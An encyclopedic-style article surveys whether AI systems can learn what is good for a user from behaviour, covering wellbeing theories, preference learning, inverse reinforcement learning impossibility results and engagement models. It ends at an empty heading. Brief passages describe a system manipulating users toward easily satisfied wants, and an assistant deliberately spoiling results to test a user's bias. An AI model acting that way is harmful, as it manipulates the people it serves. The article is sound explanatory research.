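# Whether an AI system can learn what is good for a user from their behaviour and interaction history

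## What a person's good is and what an AI system sees of it

AI assistants and recommender systems adapt to the people who use them. A recommender system, which ranks posts on a social network or films on a streaming service, relies mainly on clicks and viewing time. An assistant such as ChatGPT or Claude can use ratings, instructions and earlier conversations. A user's interaction history is the record of what they have said to a system and done with it. Companies already use such records to predict what people will click on and which answers they will rate highly. It is less clear whether a system can learn what is good for a person from such a record, however long. Computer scientists, psychologists, economists and philosophers have each worked on parts of this problem.

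### The smart pantry

*The Inversion Problem* (Kleinberg et al., 2023) illustrates the difficulty with an imaginary "smart pantry" that records what its owner eats and orders food to match. In the example, the maker cares only about repeat sales and recommendations to friends, so it has every reason to want a contented owner. The milk never runs out, and the pantry orders samples of unfamiliar foods that the owner turns out to like. But the owner cannot resist Doritos. Before the pantry arrived, they had compromised by keeping a few small bags in the house and no large ones. The pantry has data only on eating, and the owner eats whatever Doritos are there, so it gradually replaces the small bags with large ones and then orders more and more of them. The owner ends up eating far more crisps than they want to and comes close to giving the pantry away.

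Kleinberg et al. call this an inversion problem: the goal involves a mental state, but the data record only behaviour. The term comes from the natural sciences, and they illustrate it with sonar. A submarine's instruments measure how long a sound takes to return. Converting that time into a distance requires a physical model of how fast sound travels in water of a given temperature, pressure and salinity. Inferring a mental state from behaviour likewise requires a psychological model of how wants and judgements produce actions. Without one, a longer record lets the pantry predict more accurately that its owner will finish the Doritos next week, but does not help it infer the owner's mental state.

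Their real example is an audit of Facebook's Feed algorithm, which ranks friends' posts by how likely the user is to interact with them. In the United States, it systematically ranked posts by Black friends lower for White users and posts by White friends lower for Black users. In India, it ranked Muslim friends' posts lower for Hindu users. When the researchers asked users how much they wanted to see particular posts, the answers showed no such difference. Kleinberg et al. attribute the bias to quick, automatic clicking. Two comparisons support this explanation. The bias did not appear in Facebook's friend suggestions, where people choose more slowly, and it seemed to grow in a laboratory task when the experimenters added time pressure. The survey answers are imperfect evidence of what users want, since people may be reluctant to admit to such a bias even on a questionnaire.

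The four researchers still see a use for behavioural data. Reading an article to the end is more deliberate than clicking on it, so a gap between clicks and completed reads can help identify content that tempts users. A system can learn from a small survey how clicks relate to satisfaction, then apply this to millions of users who weren't surveyed. Search engines have long corrected for people's habit of clicking the top result, whatever it is.

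Kleinberg et al. use "preferences" to mean what people would choose if they chose more deliberately. The pantry therefore fails by its owner's own standard, and nobody else has to say what is good for the owner. A harder case is a person whose calm, considered choice is still bad for them. Describing that case requires an account of what a person's good is.

### Three theories of a person's good

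A person's good, or wellbeing, is what makes their life go well for them, for its own sake and not as a means to something else. Money is good for most people only because of what they can do with it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Well-Being* separates wellbeing from moral value, since a donation to charity may be morally good and good for those who receive it, while it is an open question whether it is good for the giver. Most philosophers sort theories of wellbeing into three families, following Derek Parfit's *Reasons and Persons* (1984), although *Philosophical Taxonomies of Well Being* argues for a broader classification.

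Hedonists hold that a person's good is the balance of pleasure over pain. If they are right, a system would have to find out how a user's experiences feel, how strongly and for how long, and how its own actions change the total. The wellbeing chapter of *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (Tomašev, Ktena and colleagues, 2024) points out that no instrument measures pleasure directly. Researchers therefore use proxies, such as asking people how they feel. The best-known objection to hedonism is Robert Nozick's experience machine, which would give its users any experience they liked, such as that of writing a great novel, without their actually writing one. Many people would refuse to plug in and conclude that something besides experience matters to them. The Encyclopedia entry warns against dismissing hedonism for this reason alone, since a hedonist can explain why people would have such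 intuitions even if pleasure were the only good.

On desire theories, a person's good is getting what they want. Heathwood (2014) stresses in *Desire-Fulfillment Theory* that a desire is fulfilled when the thing desired happens, whether or not the person feels any satisfaction. A system would thus have to know both what the user wants and whether it has happened. Philosophers dispute which desires count, and the Encyclopedia entry describes how they have revised the theory case by case. Counting only present desires is not enough, because an angry adolescent may want to shoot himself to spite his mother. Adding up desires over a lifetime also fails, because it would imply that a person is better off taking a free, harmless and joyless drug that causes a strong craving every morning, which the next dose then satisfies. One can give priority to desires about the shape of one's whole life, but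 then a monk raised from childhood in a monastery, who has no conception of life as a cook or a gardener, would do best to stay where he is. The usual remedy is to count the desires the person would have with full information. With each revision, a system would need facts that are further removed from what the person has done.

An objective list theory names certain things, such as knowledge and friendship, as good for people whether or not they want or enjoy them. To apply such a theory, a system would need the right list, a way to weigh its items against each other, and facts about how the user is doing on each. Data about the user can supply only those facts. Critics call such theories élitist. One reply is a hybrid view on which the listed goods benefit a person only if the person also enjoys or wants them. Another is to add autonomy, which means living one's own life in an informed way,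 to the list. The Encyclopedia entry adds that a theory of wellbeing has no direct moral implications, so someone could hold a demanding view of the good life and still oppose all interference with people's choices.

The theories often agree in practice. Nearly everyone wants friends and enjoys having them, and Gabriel observes in *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment* (2020) that most people agree that the core of wellbeing includes health, security, education, relationships and a sense of self-worth. The theories disagree more over unusual lives. John Rawls imagined a gifted person whose overriding aim is to count blades of grass. If she is fully informed and still wants to do this, a desire theorist has to accept that it is best for her, while a defender of an objective list can say that she is wasting her life. An AI system could not tell which of them is right from any record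 of her behaviour.

### Revealed, stated and informed preferences

The pantry's owner has at least two preferences about crisps. An observer who watched what they eat would infer a preference for large bags, which is called a revealed preference. If asked, they would report a stated preference for a few small ones. Economists had practical reasons for relying on choices, because feelings are hard to measure and purchases come with prices. As Heathwood recounts, early welfare economists such as A. C. Pigou used what people would pay as an indirect sign of their states of mind. Later economists dropped the states of mind and treated satisfying preferences as wellbeing itself. On their view, a record of a person's choices is close to a record of their good.

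Gabriel gives several reasons to resist that conclusion. People choose things that harm them because they lack information, are addicted, or give too little weight to the future. Someone who has had few opportunities may also learn to want little, and a system that served those wants would help keep the person in that position.

An informed preference, what someone would want for themselves if they knew and understood the relevant facts, is meant to fix some of this. In Heathwood's example, a man longs for a slice of cherry pie without knowing that he has developed a severe allergy to cherries. If he knew, he would presumably decline it. Heathwood doubts that the theory needs this fix, since eating the pie would also frustrate many later desires, such as the desire not to be ill, and simply counting desires over time already shows that the pie is bad for him. Informed preferences can also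 be a poor guide to what is good for someone now. With enough education a person might come to love caviar, but giving them caviar now would not benefit them. Philosophers therefore often ask what a fully informed version of the person would want for the actual, less informed one. Gabriel points out a further difficulty for a system that learns from data, which is that nobody can observe an informed preference. A designer has to correct the preferences that people show, and the correction has to come from somewhere other than the observed choices.

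The evidence is mixed on whether stated preferences are more trustworthy than revealed ones. *Should I State or Should I Show?* (2026) reports an experiment in which people conveyed what they wanted to an AI more accurately through choices than through written instructions, apparently because they found their preferences hard to put into words. Many did not realise this and delegated to the less accurate agent. The experiment does not settle cases like the pantry, in which people's choices may conflict with what they say they want.

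Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026), in *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards*, compared what 1,396 people said they valued in AI responses with how they rated 29,347 responses from 21 models. Features the survey did not cover, such as length and formatting, correlated with the ratings at least as strongly as text measures of the qualities it did cover. People who ranked a quality highly did favour models that other participants perceived as strong on it, but their stated priorities were of little use for predicting which concrete features they preferred. Specific requests were more informative. When someone had complained that answers were too long, even in a previous conversation, their ratings rose less with length than other people's did.

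### How a system learns from one person

Preference learning means fitting a model of what someone wants to their choices, ratings or words. The model usually takes the form of a reward function, a rule that gives each outcome or action a number for how much the person wants it. To get from choices to numbers, the designer has to assume something about how people choose. Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, describe the most common assumption, which researchers call Boltzmann rationality:

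P(c) ∝ exp(β · E[U(c)])

The probability that a person makes choice c rises with its expected utility, E[U(c)], meaning how much the person can expect to like the result. The parameter β measures how reliably the person picks the better option. At zero they choose at random, and as β grows they get closer to choosing the best option every time. With β at 1 and two options one unit of utility apart, the formula predicts that the person will pick the better one about 73 per cent of the time. Run backwards, it converts a 73 per cent rate of choosing large bags of crisps into a utility gap of one unit in their favour. The formula treats departures from the best choice as random noise, so a steady weakness for crisps enters the reward function as a strong liking for them. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues argue more generally that people's errors are systematic and that models of this kind omit the systematic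 part.

Recommender systems apply a similar idea on a large scale. They use past engagement, such as clicks and time spent, to predict how likely a user is to interact with each new item, and rank the items by that prediction.

Language models learn from feedback less directly. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare pairs of responses, and a second model learns to predict which response they will prefer. The developer then fine-tunes (further trains) the language model so that its responses score well on that prediction. The people comparing responses are typically hired raters, who answer questions such as how well a response follows the instructions. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues note that the raters are judging whether something is good of its kind, and that these judgements do not cover what is good for the user as a whole. They find this acceptable for narrow tasks but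 worry about general assistants that serve one person over long periods.

Researchers rarely draw the distinction. In *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment*, Smart, Ahmed and colleagues (2026) reviewed 94 much-cited papers on aligning AI with human values and judged that 79 per cent never define values and 82 per cent use preferences as a stand-in for them. The second figure is probably an overestimate, because they gathered papers that cite four well-known works, most of which are about training on human feedback. Laukkonen, Krier and colleagues (2026), some of whom work at Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic, are among the exceptions. In *Positive Alignment*, they argue that developers should aim directly at human flourishing, on terms that users set for themselves, because the preferences used in training do not necessarily match it.

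A model can also be adapted to one particular user. The system in *After Talking with 1,000 Personas* (2026) first learns common patterns of preference from conversations with simulated users. It then adjusts to its owner from light feedback, on the owner's device and without retraining. Commercial assistants can also use long-term memory, which consists of facts and summaries about a user that the assistant keeps between conversations and reads before it answers. Such notes, like the numbers in a reward function, form a user model, a representation of what a particular user is like and wants. It is uncertain how much adapting to the individual helps. In the data that Chen and colleagues studied, the best use of personal information improved the prediction of a user's choices by 0.13 percentage points, while a stronger model of people in general improved it by 1.11. However, participants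 had a median of only six conversations each, far fewer than a regular user has.

### From the record to the person's good

To learn what is good for a user from their interaction history, a system has to infer the user's preferences from their behaviour, what is good for them from those preferences, and what the rest of their life is like from the part that is recorded.

In the pantry example, the failure lies in inferring preference from behaviour. An empty bag of crisps is consistent with an owner who loves crisps and with one who cannot resist them. Mathematicians have studied how far any amount of such data could distinguish the two. Other evidence can help, such as a complaint, the owner's answer to a question, or the fact that they used to buy only small bags.

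The cherry pie example shows that knowing what a person wants is not enough to know what is good for him. The man really does want the pie, and a system that infers this from his behaviour is right. But he doesn't know a certain fact about cherries and his own body. A doctor could tell him that fact without ever asking about his tastes, and a system with medical knowledge might be able to as well. The system would have less basis for judging what is good for the grass-counter, who is missing no facts.

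Even if a system read every recorded choice correctly, it would still have to infer the whole of a person's life from part of it. The pantry has no data on restaurant meals, on a worrying blood test, or on why its owner once resolved to eat better. Choices also reveal preferences only about situations that people have actually faced, as Gabriel notes, so emergencies and other rare events hardly appear in the data. Some philosophers hold that the order of events matters, so that a life which starts badly and improves is better than one which declines, even if both contain the same total of good. On that view, nobody can value a month of someone's life properly without knowing what came before and after it. A detailed record of one important matter can also leave out most of what counts. In a study of people towards the end of life, cited by Tomašev and colleagues, illness accounted for only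 20 per cent of the variation in how well people said they were doing, though one would expect it to dominate.

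## Proofs about what behaviour alone can reveal

Inverse reinforcement learning is the mathematical study of how to infer preferences from behaviour. In ordinary reinforcement learning, a programmer supplies a reward function and an algorithm searches for the behaviour that produces the most reward. The inverse problem, which Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell formally introduced in 2000, is to find the reward function behind observed behaviour.

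In the standard model, a person moves between states, such as standing in the kitchen at ten in the evening with tea and whisky on the shelf. In each state the person takes an action, which leads with some probability to a new state. A policy lists what the person would do in every state. The planner is the process, biases included, that turns the person's reward function into a policy. An observer who sees the policy and knows the planner can infer at least part of the reward function. Most algorithms assume a planner that always finds the best policy, or one that deviates from it only through random noise, as in the Boltzmann formula.

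### Any goal can explain any behaviour

In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, Armstrong and Mindermann (2018) examine what an observer can infer without assuming a planner. They describe a person as a pair (p, R), a planner and a reward function, which together produce the policy π, so that p(R) = π. They give the observer perfect knowledge of the policy, which is far more information than any real system has. This observer already knows what the person would do in every situation, so a longer interaction history would add nothing.

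Their first theorem is that for any policy and any reward function, some planner turns that reward function into that policy. The proof uses a planner that produces the observed policy whatever reward function it is given, which makes every reward function compatible with the observed behaviour. A user who drinks whisky every night might therefore want whisky, tea or something unrelated to drinks, depending on how their planner turns wants into actions.

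Armstrong and Mindermann describe three pairs that fit any behaviour perfectly and explain nothing, which they call degenerate:

- The person wants nothing. Every action has a reward of 0, and the person follows the policy as a fixed rule.
- The person wants to do exactly what they do. The observed action in each state has a reward of 1 and every other action has a reward of 0. The planner picks the action with the highest immediate reward.
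- The person wants to avoid exactly what they do. The observed action has a reward of −1 and every other action has a reward of 0. The planner picks the action with the lowest immediate reward.

The differences matter once a system acts on what it has inferred. If the user wants nothing, it makes no difference what the system pours. If they want what they choose, it should pour whisky, and if they want to avoid what they choose, it should pour anything else.

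Armstrong and Mindermann apply to such systems a bound on regret that Everitt and colleagues proved in 2017 for agents that receive a corrupted reward signal. Regret is the value that a policy loses compared with the best available policy for the true reward function. Whatever policy a system follows, there is some reward function for which its regret is at least half of the largest regret possible.

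An example with two drinks shows where the half comes from. Let rewards run from −1 to 1. Pouring tea for someone who gives tea −1 and whisky 1, or the reverse, is the worst possible mistake and loses 2 compared with pouring the other drink. A system that always pours the same drink risks this loss. A system that tosses a coin gets 0 on average where the best policy gets 1, so it loses 1, which is half of 2. Choosing between the drinks with any other probabilities loses more than 1 on average with one of the two kinds of user. The bound describes the worst case among all conceivable reward functions and doesn't show how often that case would arise. A system that could safely assume that most whisky drinkers like whisky would do much better on average, but that is an assumption about how people pursue what they want.

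### Whether simple explanations are better ones

Armstrong and Mindermann argue that the strange planners cannot be eliminated by Occam's razor, the preference scientists have for simpler theories when many fit the same data. They measure simplicity by Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest computer program that produces a description of something.

Anyone who has a planner and a reward function can compute the policy by applying the planner to the reward function. This takes very little extra code, so no pair that fits the behaviour can be much simpler than the policy itself. A short program can also build each degenerate pair from the policy, so these pairs are about as simple as any explanation of the behaviour can be. A similar argument covers the pair that describes the person as wanting the opposite of what they really want and always picking the worst option by that standard.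 Turning the true pair into this one requires only two minus signs, so the two are about equally complex.

Armstrong and Mindermann call these two conclusions "semi-formal". The length of a program depends on the programming language, and one could design a language in which the true explanation of a person is a single symbol. They then prove exact versions of both conclusions for any language in which a few basic operations, such as applying a planner or flipping a sign, need only short programs. They rely on intuition to judge how short is short enough. In an appendix they extend the result to measures that also count a program's running time, though they only sketch the proof.

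They also conjecture, based on mostly qualitative arguments, that the explanation most people would find reasonable is more complex than the degenerate ones. A reasonable explanation has to specify the size of every bias. In one experiment, for example, the last digits of people's social security numbers influenced how much they would pay for goods, and the effect seemed to be stronger for chocolate than for wine. People also disagree about what counts as irrational, and centuries of work on human rationality have not produced a simple method for separating wants from mistakes.

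These arguments show that the reasonable explanation is complicated, but not that it is more complicated than the shortest program that reproduces the person's behaviour. The person's real psychology might be that shortest program, in which case the degenerate pairs would be slightly longer. Even a slight difference could matter, because the usual way of favouring simplicity halves an explanation's weight with every additional bit, so a ten-bit difference would put the odds at about 1,000 to 1 in favour of the shorter explanation. In practice this offers little help, since no general procedure can compute Kolmogorov complexity and the order of near ties depends on the choice of programming language. The conjecture remains open, but the theorem that any reward function fits any behaviour does not depend on it.

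### Tea or whisky

Suppose that a system offers a user tea or whisky every night and the user always takes whisky. The system considers two explanations, "wants whisky, chooses well" and "wants tea, chooses badly". Its designers have set the starting odds at 90 to 10 in favour of the first. Bayes' rule gives the new odds after each observation:

new odds = old odds × P(observation, if they want whisky) ÷ P(observation, if they want tea)

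Both explanations predict whisky with certainty, so every night the system multiplies the odds by 1. The odds stay at 90 to 10 whether it observes 3 nights or 3,000. They also stay there if the user occasionally slips and takes the other drink, as long as both explanations predict the same rate of slips. The system still forecasts the user's choices almost perfectly.

One morning the user says that they wish they had drunk the tea. The designers assume that someone who wants whisky would say this with probability 0.1, and someone who wants tea with probability 0.6. The odds that the user wants whisky rather than tea become 90 × 0.1 to 10 × 0.6, or 60 to 40. A second such remark, if it is independent of the first, would make them 20 to 80. Under these assumptions, a longer record becomes informative.

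The conclusion depends on the two probabilities, and other designers might choose different ones:

| Assumption about the morning remark | Probability if the user wants whisky | Probability if the user wants tea | Odds after one remark |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regret is usually sincere | 0.1 | 0.6 | 60 to 40 |
| Everyone grumbles in the morning | 0.6 | 0.6 | 90 to 10 |
| People who enjoyed the evening most make a show of regretting it | 0.6 | 0.1 | 98 to 2 |

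Recording more mornings would show how often this user expresses regret, but not which row of the table is right. Speech is also behaviour, so either explanation can be extended to predict exactly how often the user complains. For example, a user who complains on three mornings in ten might want whisky and also enjoy complaining that often.

Armstrong uses the term "normative assumption" for an assumption that separates two explanations of the same behaviour. In a blog post on regret, *Normative assumptions*, he imagines someone who receives either a sword or an iPhone, and who says they are happy with the sword and unhappy with the iPhone. If expressions of regret are accurate, the person prefers the sword. Even then, they might be hopelessly irrational, and might want the sword, try to lie about it, and fail. Armstrong shows that a normative assumption can be either an extra rule for updating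 the odds or different starting odds. In the tea example, the designers could equally have started at 60 to 40 for users who talk this way.

He considers the regret assumption useful but incomplete. People say one thing about a present in private and another to the beloved relative who has just given it to them, so the system would also need to know when to believe expressions of regret. A later post, also titled *Normative assumptions*, extends the idea from regret to other things people say.

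Information about how someone reaches a decision might help show what they want when their actions do not. Armstrong and Mindermann give the example of a poker player with a very strong hand who must call or fold against an opponent who is betting confidently. She might call because she wants his money and trusts the probabilities, which favour her, or because she wants to flatter him by losing and believes from his manner that he holds the one hand that beats hers. An observer who could read her reasoning would know which explanation was right, provided that they could tell which parts of it represented the cards and which represented the opponent. Identifying those parts in a human brain is an unsolved problem.

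The same ambiguity arises when a system has shaped the behaviour it is learning from. If a manipulative advertisement leads someone to buy a product, the purchase is consistent both with the person liking the product and with successful manipulation. Armstrong and Mindermann point out that a system unsure which explanation is right could even gain, by its own calculation, from pushing people towards wants that are easy to satisfy.

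### Ambiguities that more observation can reduce

Some limits on inverse reinforcement learning are much less severe. *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Amin and Singh, 2016) distinguishes rewards that differ only in notation from rewards that can't be told apart for lack of evidence. Rewards of 1, 2, 3 and 4 for four states lead to the same choices as rewards of 0, ⅓, ⅔ and 1, because only the units and the starting point differ. No experiment can distinguish them, and a system that only chooses on the person's behalf doesn't need to. The difference would matter for measuring wellbeing, however, because adding the same amount to every state's reward changes no choice. Choices alone therefore cannot show whether a person's life is pleasant or miserable overall.

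A single environment may not test the relevant preference. Amin and Singh prove that an observer who can design the environments, and watch the same agent in each, needs only a few experiments to learn the reward function as fully as anyone could. An assistant might approximate this by observing someone at home, at work and on holiday. The proof assumes that the agent behaves optimally in every environment, an assumption that Armstrong and Mindermann drop. Without it, the result of an experiment can be ambiguous. If the system moves the whisky to a high cupboard and the user has tea instead, they may not have wanted whisky very much, or they may have wanted tea all along but been unable to resist a bottle in plain sight.

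Economists who study choices over time have met related problems. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reviews proofs that, without further restrictions, behaviour cannot identify a person's rewards, beliefs and patience together. Someone who saves nothing for retirement may not care about comfort in old age, may expect to die young, or may care little about the distant future in general. If an observer already knows the person's goal, such as a server's goal of winning the game, they can use the behaviour to learn about beliefs instead. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) makes a similar point about rewards alone. Many reward functions generate the same data, so no statistical method can distinguish between them, and analysts adopt a convention to select one.

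Such ambiguity can matter even when the observer knows exactly how a person makes decisions. *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting* (Skalse and Abate, 2025) studies people who discount the future hyperbolically. An exponential discounter reduces the value of a reward by the same proportion for each step of delay, so they never change their mind just because time has passed. A hyperbolic discounter gives a reward t steps away a weight of 1/(1 + kt), which falls steeply at first and then levels off. Psychologists find that hyperbolic discounting describes people better.

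In their example, with k = 1, buying a gym membership has a reward of −1, exercising −16, enjoying the benefits 30, and going home 0. On the day of purchase, the whole plan is worth −1 − 16/2 + 30/3 = 1, so it seems worthwhile. After the purchase, exercising is worth −16 + 30/2 = −1, so going home is better. Someone who does not foresee this change buys the membership and then goes home, while someone who does foresee it never buys one.

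A second person might get a reward of 1 from buying the membership, −1 from exercising and 0 from its benefits. If this person also discounts hyperbolically without foreseeing it, the sums come to 1 at the time of purchase and −1 at the gym, as before. The two people therefore behave identically, even if both choose with some random noise. A patient adviser would tell the first person to exercise, since the undiscounted total is 13, but would tell the second to keep the membership and not exercise. Skalse and Abate prove that nearly every environment allows such pairs. Even with unlimited data and the correct model of how a person plans, an observer could not work out what that person would do if they discounted consistently.

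Their theorems concern one environment at a time, and a different environment would help distinguish these two people. If the gym closed but went on selling memberships, the first person would lose interest and the second would not. The ambiguity is therefore milder than in the whisky example, where each new situation allows a new account of how the user makes mistakes.

A record of someone's behaviour can also fail to determine what they would do in unfamiliar circumstances. Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025), in *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, studied AI agents that make the best choice given their own model of the world. In one example, an agent has correctly learned the effects of two treatments. It then meets patients who also take a drug that holds their blood pressure at a fixed level. Two internal models fit everything the agent has done so far, but the agent would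 choose a different treatment for these patients under each. In other cases an observer can rule out some choices. The mathematics does not depend on the agent being artificial, so the same limits would apply to an idealised person.

### Inference from a restricted set of planners

A designer can avoid the conclusion of Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem by considering only some planners. In *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents*, Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman (2016) built a system that infers a person's preferences, beliefs and biases together. The system allows for people who may hold false beliefs, choose with some random noise, and discount hyperbolically, with or without foreseeing that they will change their minds. It assigns a starting probability to each combination of preferences, beliefs and biases, and updates these probabilities as it observes the person's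 choices.

They tested it on simple maps of a town with a vegetarian café and a doughnut shop. Someone who sets out for the café but goes into the doughnut shop on the way has behaved oddly whichever place they prefer. The behaviour makes sense if they preferred the café from a distance but gave in to temptation when they reached the doughnut shop. In a series of three trips, the person ended up at the doughnut shop twice and at the café once. A system that allowed only for random error concluded that they preferred doughnuts. The system that allowed for temptation gave a probability of 0.59 that they preferred the café.

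This is a real but small gain, since the system's conclusion differed from a simple count of choices for a plausible reason. The figure rose when the researchers assumed in advance that random error was less likely, so it partly reflects their assumptions. The system could draw its conclusion because the route varied with how close the temptation was, but a user who drinks whisky every night in the same kitchen provides no such variation. The set of planners also excludes people who systematically pursue the opposite of what they want, so the system never has to rule them out.

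Evans and colleagues also asked 120 people to rate explanations of similar trips, after showing them earlier trips that suggested a preference for the café. The participants gave the highest ratings to explanations that involved giving in to temptation or avoiding it. The walkers were drawings on a map and had no real preferences, so the experiment could only compare the system's inferences with people's judgments.

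Recent work has extended the approach. *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (2026) estimates the preferences of language models playing games, together with their short-sighted planning, tendency to repeat earlier choices, and lapses. *Decision Making under Dual-System Thinking* (2026) models a person's choices as the joint result of a quick process and a deliberate one. Choices between pairs of options are not enough to separate the two processes. However, the deliberate ranking can be recovered by observing, for each pair among three options, how the odds between the two change when the third is added. This proves that behaviour can reveal people's considered preferences if their minds work as the model describes.

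The true planner may not be in the set. In *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Skalse and Abate (2024) consider some mismatch unavoidable, since a complete account of how wants produce actions would answer many of the main questions in fields such as psychology and cognitive science. They cite experiments by Chan and colleagues showing that a wrong planner can cause large errors in the inferred reward function, and that the errors shrink as the planner becomes more accurate. Better psychological models should therefore improve inference, even if they are never perfect. Shah and colleagues (2019) tried instead to learn the planner from data, separately from the reward function, but ran into considerable practical difficulties.

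People may also still be finding out what they like. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a film viewer who tries many genres before settling on thrillers. If an observer assumes only that the viewer's average regret shrinks towards zero, the observer can learn which option is best for the viewer by guessing whatever they chose last. But no method is guaranteed to learn how much the viewer prefers that option to the others, however long the record. If the observer assumes instead that the viewer comes to choose by the Boltzmann formula, the observer can also learn the strength of the preferences from how often the viewer makes each choice. Both versions assume that experience eventually corrects the person's mistakes, so they do not cover people who never learn from it, such as a whisky drinker who keeps making the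 same mistake.

Biechy, Li and colleagues (2026), in *From Observation to Intervention*, study users who misjudge the results of their choices. Their hypothetical user repeatedly picks from several options, each with a fixed success rate, and learns from the results. Suppose the user notices every success but mistakes 40 per cent of failures for successes. An option that succeeds half the time will then appear to succeed 70 per cent of the time. An observer who sees only the choices cannot distinguish this user from an unbiased one whose options really are that good. Biechy and colleagues prove that the odds the observer assigns to these two explanations never change. An observer who also knew the real success rates could often tell which was correct.

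They also prove that intervening can reveal confirmation bias, the tendency to overlook evidence against what one already believes. The observer makes a trusted option fail several times in a row. An unbiased user gives up on it, while a user with a strong confirmation bias keeps choosing it. With enough failures, the observer can make the chance of a wrong verdict arbitrarily small. The proof assumes that the user initially trusts the option strongly and that the observer knows what each kind of user would do. An assistant that used this test would deliberately spoil results for the person it serves. The test can also fail for biases that do not depend on the user's beliefs. It is not known whether an observer could detect confirmation bias without intervening.

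### Assumptions that people already share

People constantly infer what others want and often agree about it, even though the theorem applies to them as much as to machines. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share normative assumptions that they did not learn from observation alone. Armstrong's 2018 post *Figuring out what Alice wants* describes the problem as "impossible in theory, but doable in practice". Developers could extract the assumptions that people already use instead of deriving the right ones from first principles.

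This is a strong reply for ordinary cases. Almost everyone would regard the effect of social security numbers on prices as a mistake, not as a sign that the buyers value chocolate more. The participants who saw the doughnut shop in the maps readily gave temptation as an explanation. Agreement is weaker elsewhere. Armstrong and Mindermann cite a study in which Americans and Indians explained the same behaviour in systematically different ways, and an experiment on a well-known gambling puzzle in which people disagreed about the rational choice and some changed their minds after hearing an argument. Shared assumptions might settle the case of a whisky drinker who is miserable every morning, but not that of the woman who counts blades of grass, about whom philosophers disagree even when they have all the facts. Even when a community agrees about what someone wants, it can be wrong.

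Language models may have picked up many of these assumptions already, because their training text includes novels, advice columns and biographies in which people explain why others act as they do and where they go wrong. The theorem does not rule this out. Given enough examples, a model can learn to predict what most people would say about the whisky drinker. But most people could be wrong, and a developer who relies on the model's verdict is assuming that they are right. The developer could test the model by comparing its verdicts with those of human judges, with what the user says the next morning, or with what the user says a year later. The three may differ, and the developer would have to decide which counts as the correct answer.

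## Models of users whose choices conflict with their judgement or change

Given Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem, a designer must assume something about how people turn wants into behaviour. Behavioural economists commonly assume that each person contains two decision-makers, one quick and impulsive, the other slower and able to look ahead, often called system 1 and system 2. *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2022) applies this idea to online platforms. The platform in its model aims to benefit its users but can observe only how much they consume.

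### A platform that sees only engagement

In the model, a user works through a stream of items, such as posts or videos, one at a time. Four quantities determine what happens:

- v is the average value of an item to system 2, for as long as the user still wants more.
- W is what the user would gain by spending the same time on something else.
- q is the probability, after each item, that system 2 still wants another. Once it has had enough, further items are worth nothing to it.
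- p is the probability that an item hooks system 1. The user then moves on to the next item automatically, without considering whether to leave. Kleinberg and colleagues call p the "moreishness" of the content.

System 2 decides whether to open the app, and it correctly predicts how much time system 1 will waste. Once the session has started, system 2 can end it only after an item that fails to hook system 1.

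A session starts with a stretch in which the user wants to be there. This lasts 1/(1 − q) items on average, and each item brings a net gain of v − W. After that, system 2 has had enough, but the user stays for as long as the items keep hooking system 1. This adds p/(1 − p) items on average, and each of them costs the user W. Adding the two stretches together gives:

average session length = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)

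average net benefit = (v − W)/(1 − q) − pW/(1 − p)

If the net benefit would be negative, the user never opens the app. Suppose W is 1, v is 2 and q is 0.8, so the user wants five items per session. The table shows the effect of increasing only the content's moreishness.

| Chance that an item hooks system 1 | Unwanted items | Session length | Net benefit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 5 | 5 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 6 | 4 |
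| 0.8 | 4 | 9 | 1 |
| 5/6 | 5 | 10 | 0 |
| 0.9 | 9 | 14, if the user came | −4, so the user stays away |

If a platform tried increasingly moreish content, its sessions would double in length and then stop altogether. Kleinberg and colleagues prove that, when only moreishness varies, the content with the longest sessions gives the user exactly zero net benefit. They suggest this could explain why some of a platform's heaviest users suddenly delete their accounts.

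Sessions can also lengthen because the content improves. If no item hooks system 1 and q rises from 0.8 to 8/9, sessions grow from five items to nine and the net benefit grows from 5 to 9. The platform would record nine-item sessions both here and in the third row of the table, where the user gains only 1. A platform that wanted to help the user would still have difficulty telling the two cases apart, as would a browser plug-in that re-ranked posts purely for the user's benefit but learned only from their activity.

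Moreishness is not always bad, because people often enjoy the things that hook them. Suppose that v rises with p, from 2 when p is 0 towards 3 as p approaches 1. The net benefit then rises from 5 to about 6.5 when p is 0.55, before falling to zero when p is about 0.9 and sessions average 14.5 items. A platform would therefore help its users by increasing engagement a little, but would leave them with no net benefit if it increased engagement as far as possible.

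The most engaging content can differ from the most beneficial content even when system 1 isn't keeping the user watching. Suppose a user wants to fix a tap, and each video takes time worth 1 to them. Two short videos worth 3 each would bring a net benefit of 4. A padded series of five videos worth 1.5 each would keep the user longer but bring a net benefit of only 2.5. Kleinberg and colleagues prove that, in their model, the most engaging content can differ from the most beneficial only by being more moreish or by holding the user's interest for longer while offering less value per item. If no content is very moreish and all of it is about equally valuable, a platform that maximises engagement comes close to maximising benefit. They compare such content to salad, which a host can safely keep refilling, and moreish content to crisps.

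The model treats every item as a random draw from the same source, and it ignores addiction, in which past use changes how much a person enjoys later use. It also assumes that users foresee their own weakness, which protects them. If the user in the table believed that p was 0.5 when it was really 0.9, they would keep coming back, and on each visit they would consume 14 items and end up worse off by 4. The platform's engagement figures would then be highest for the users it harmed most.

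### Signals that could reveal benefit

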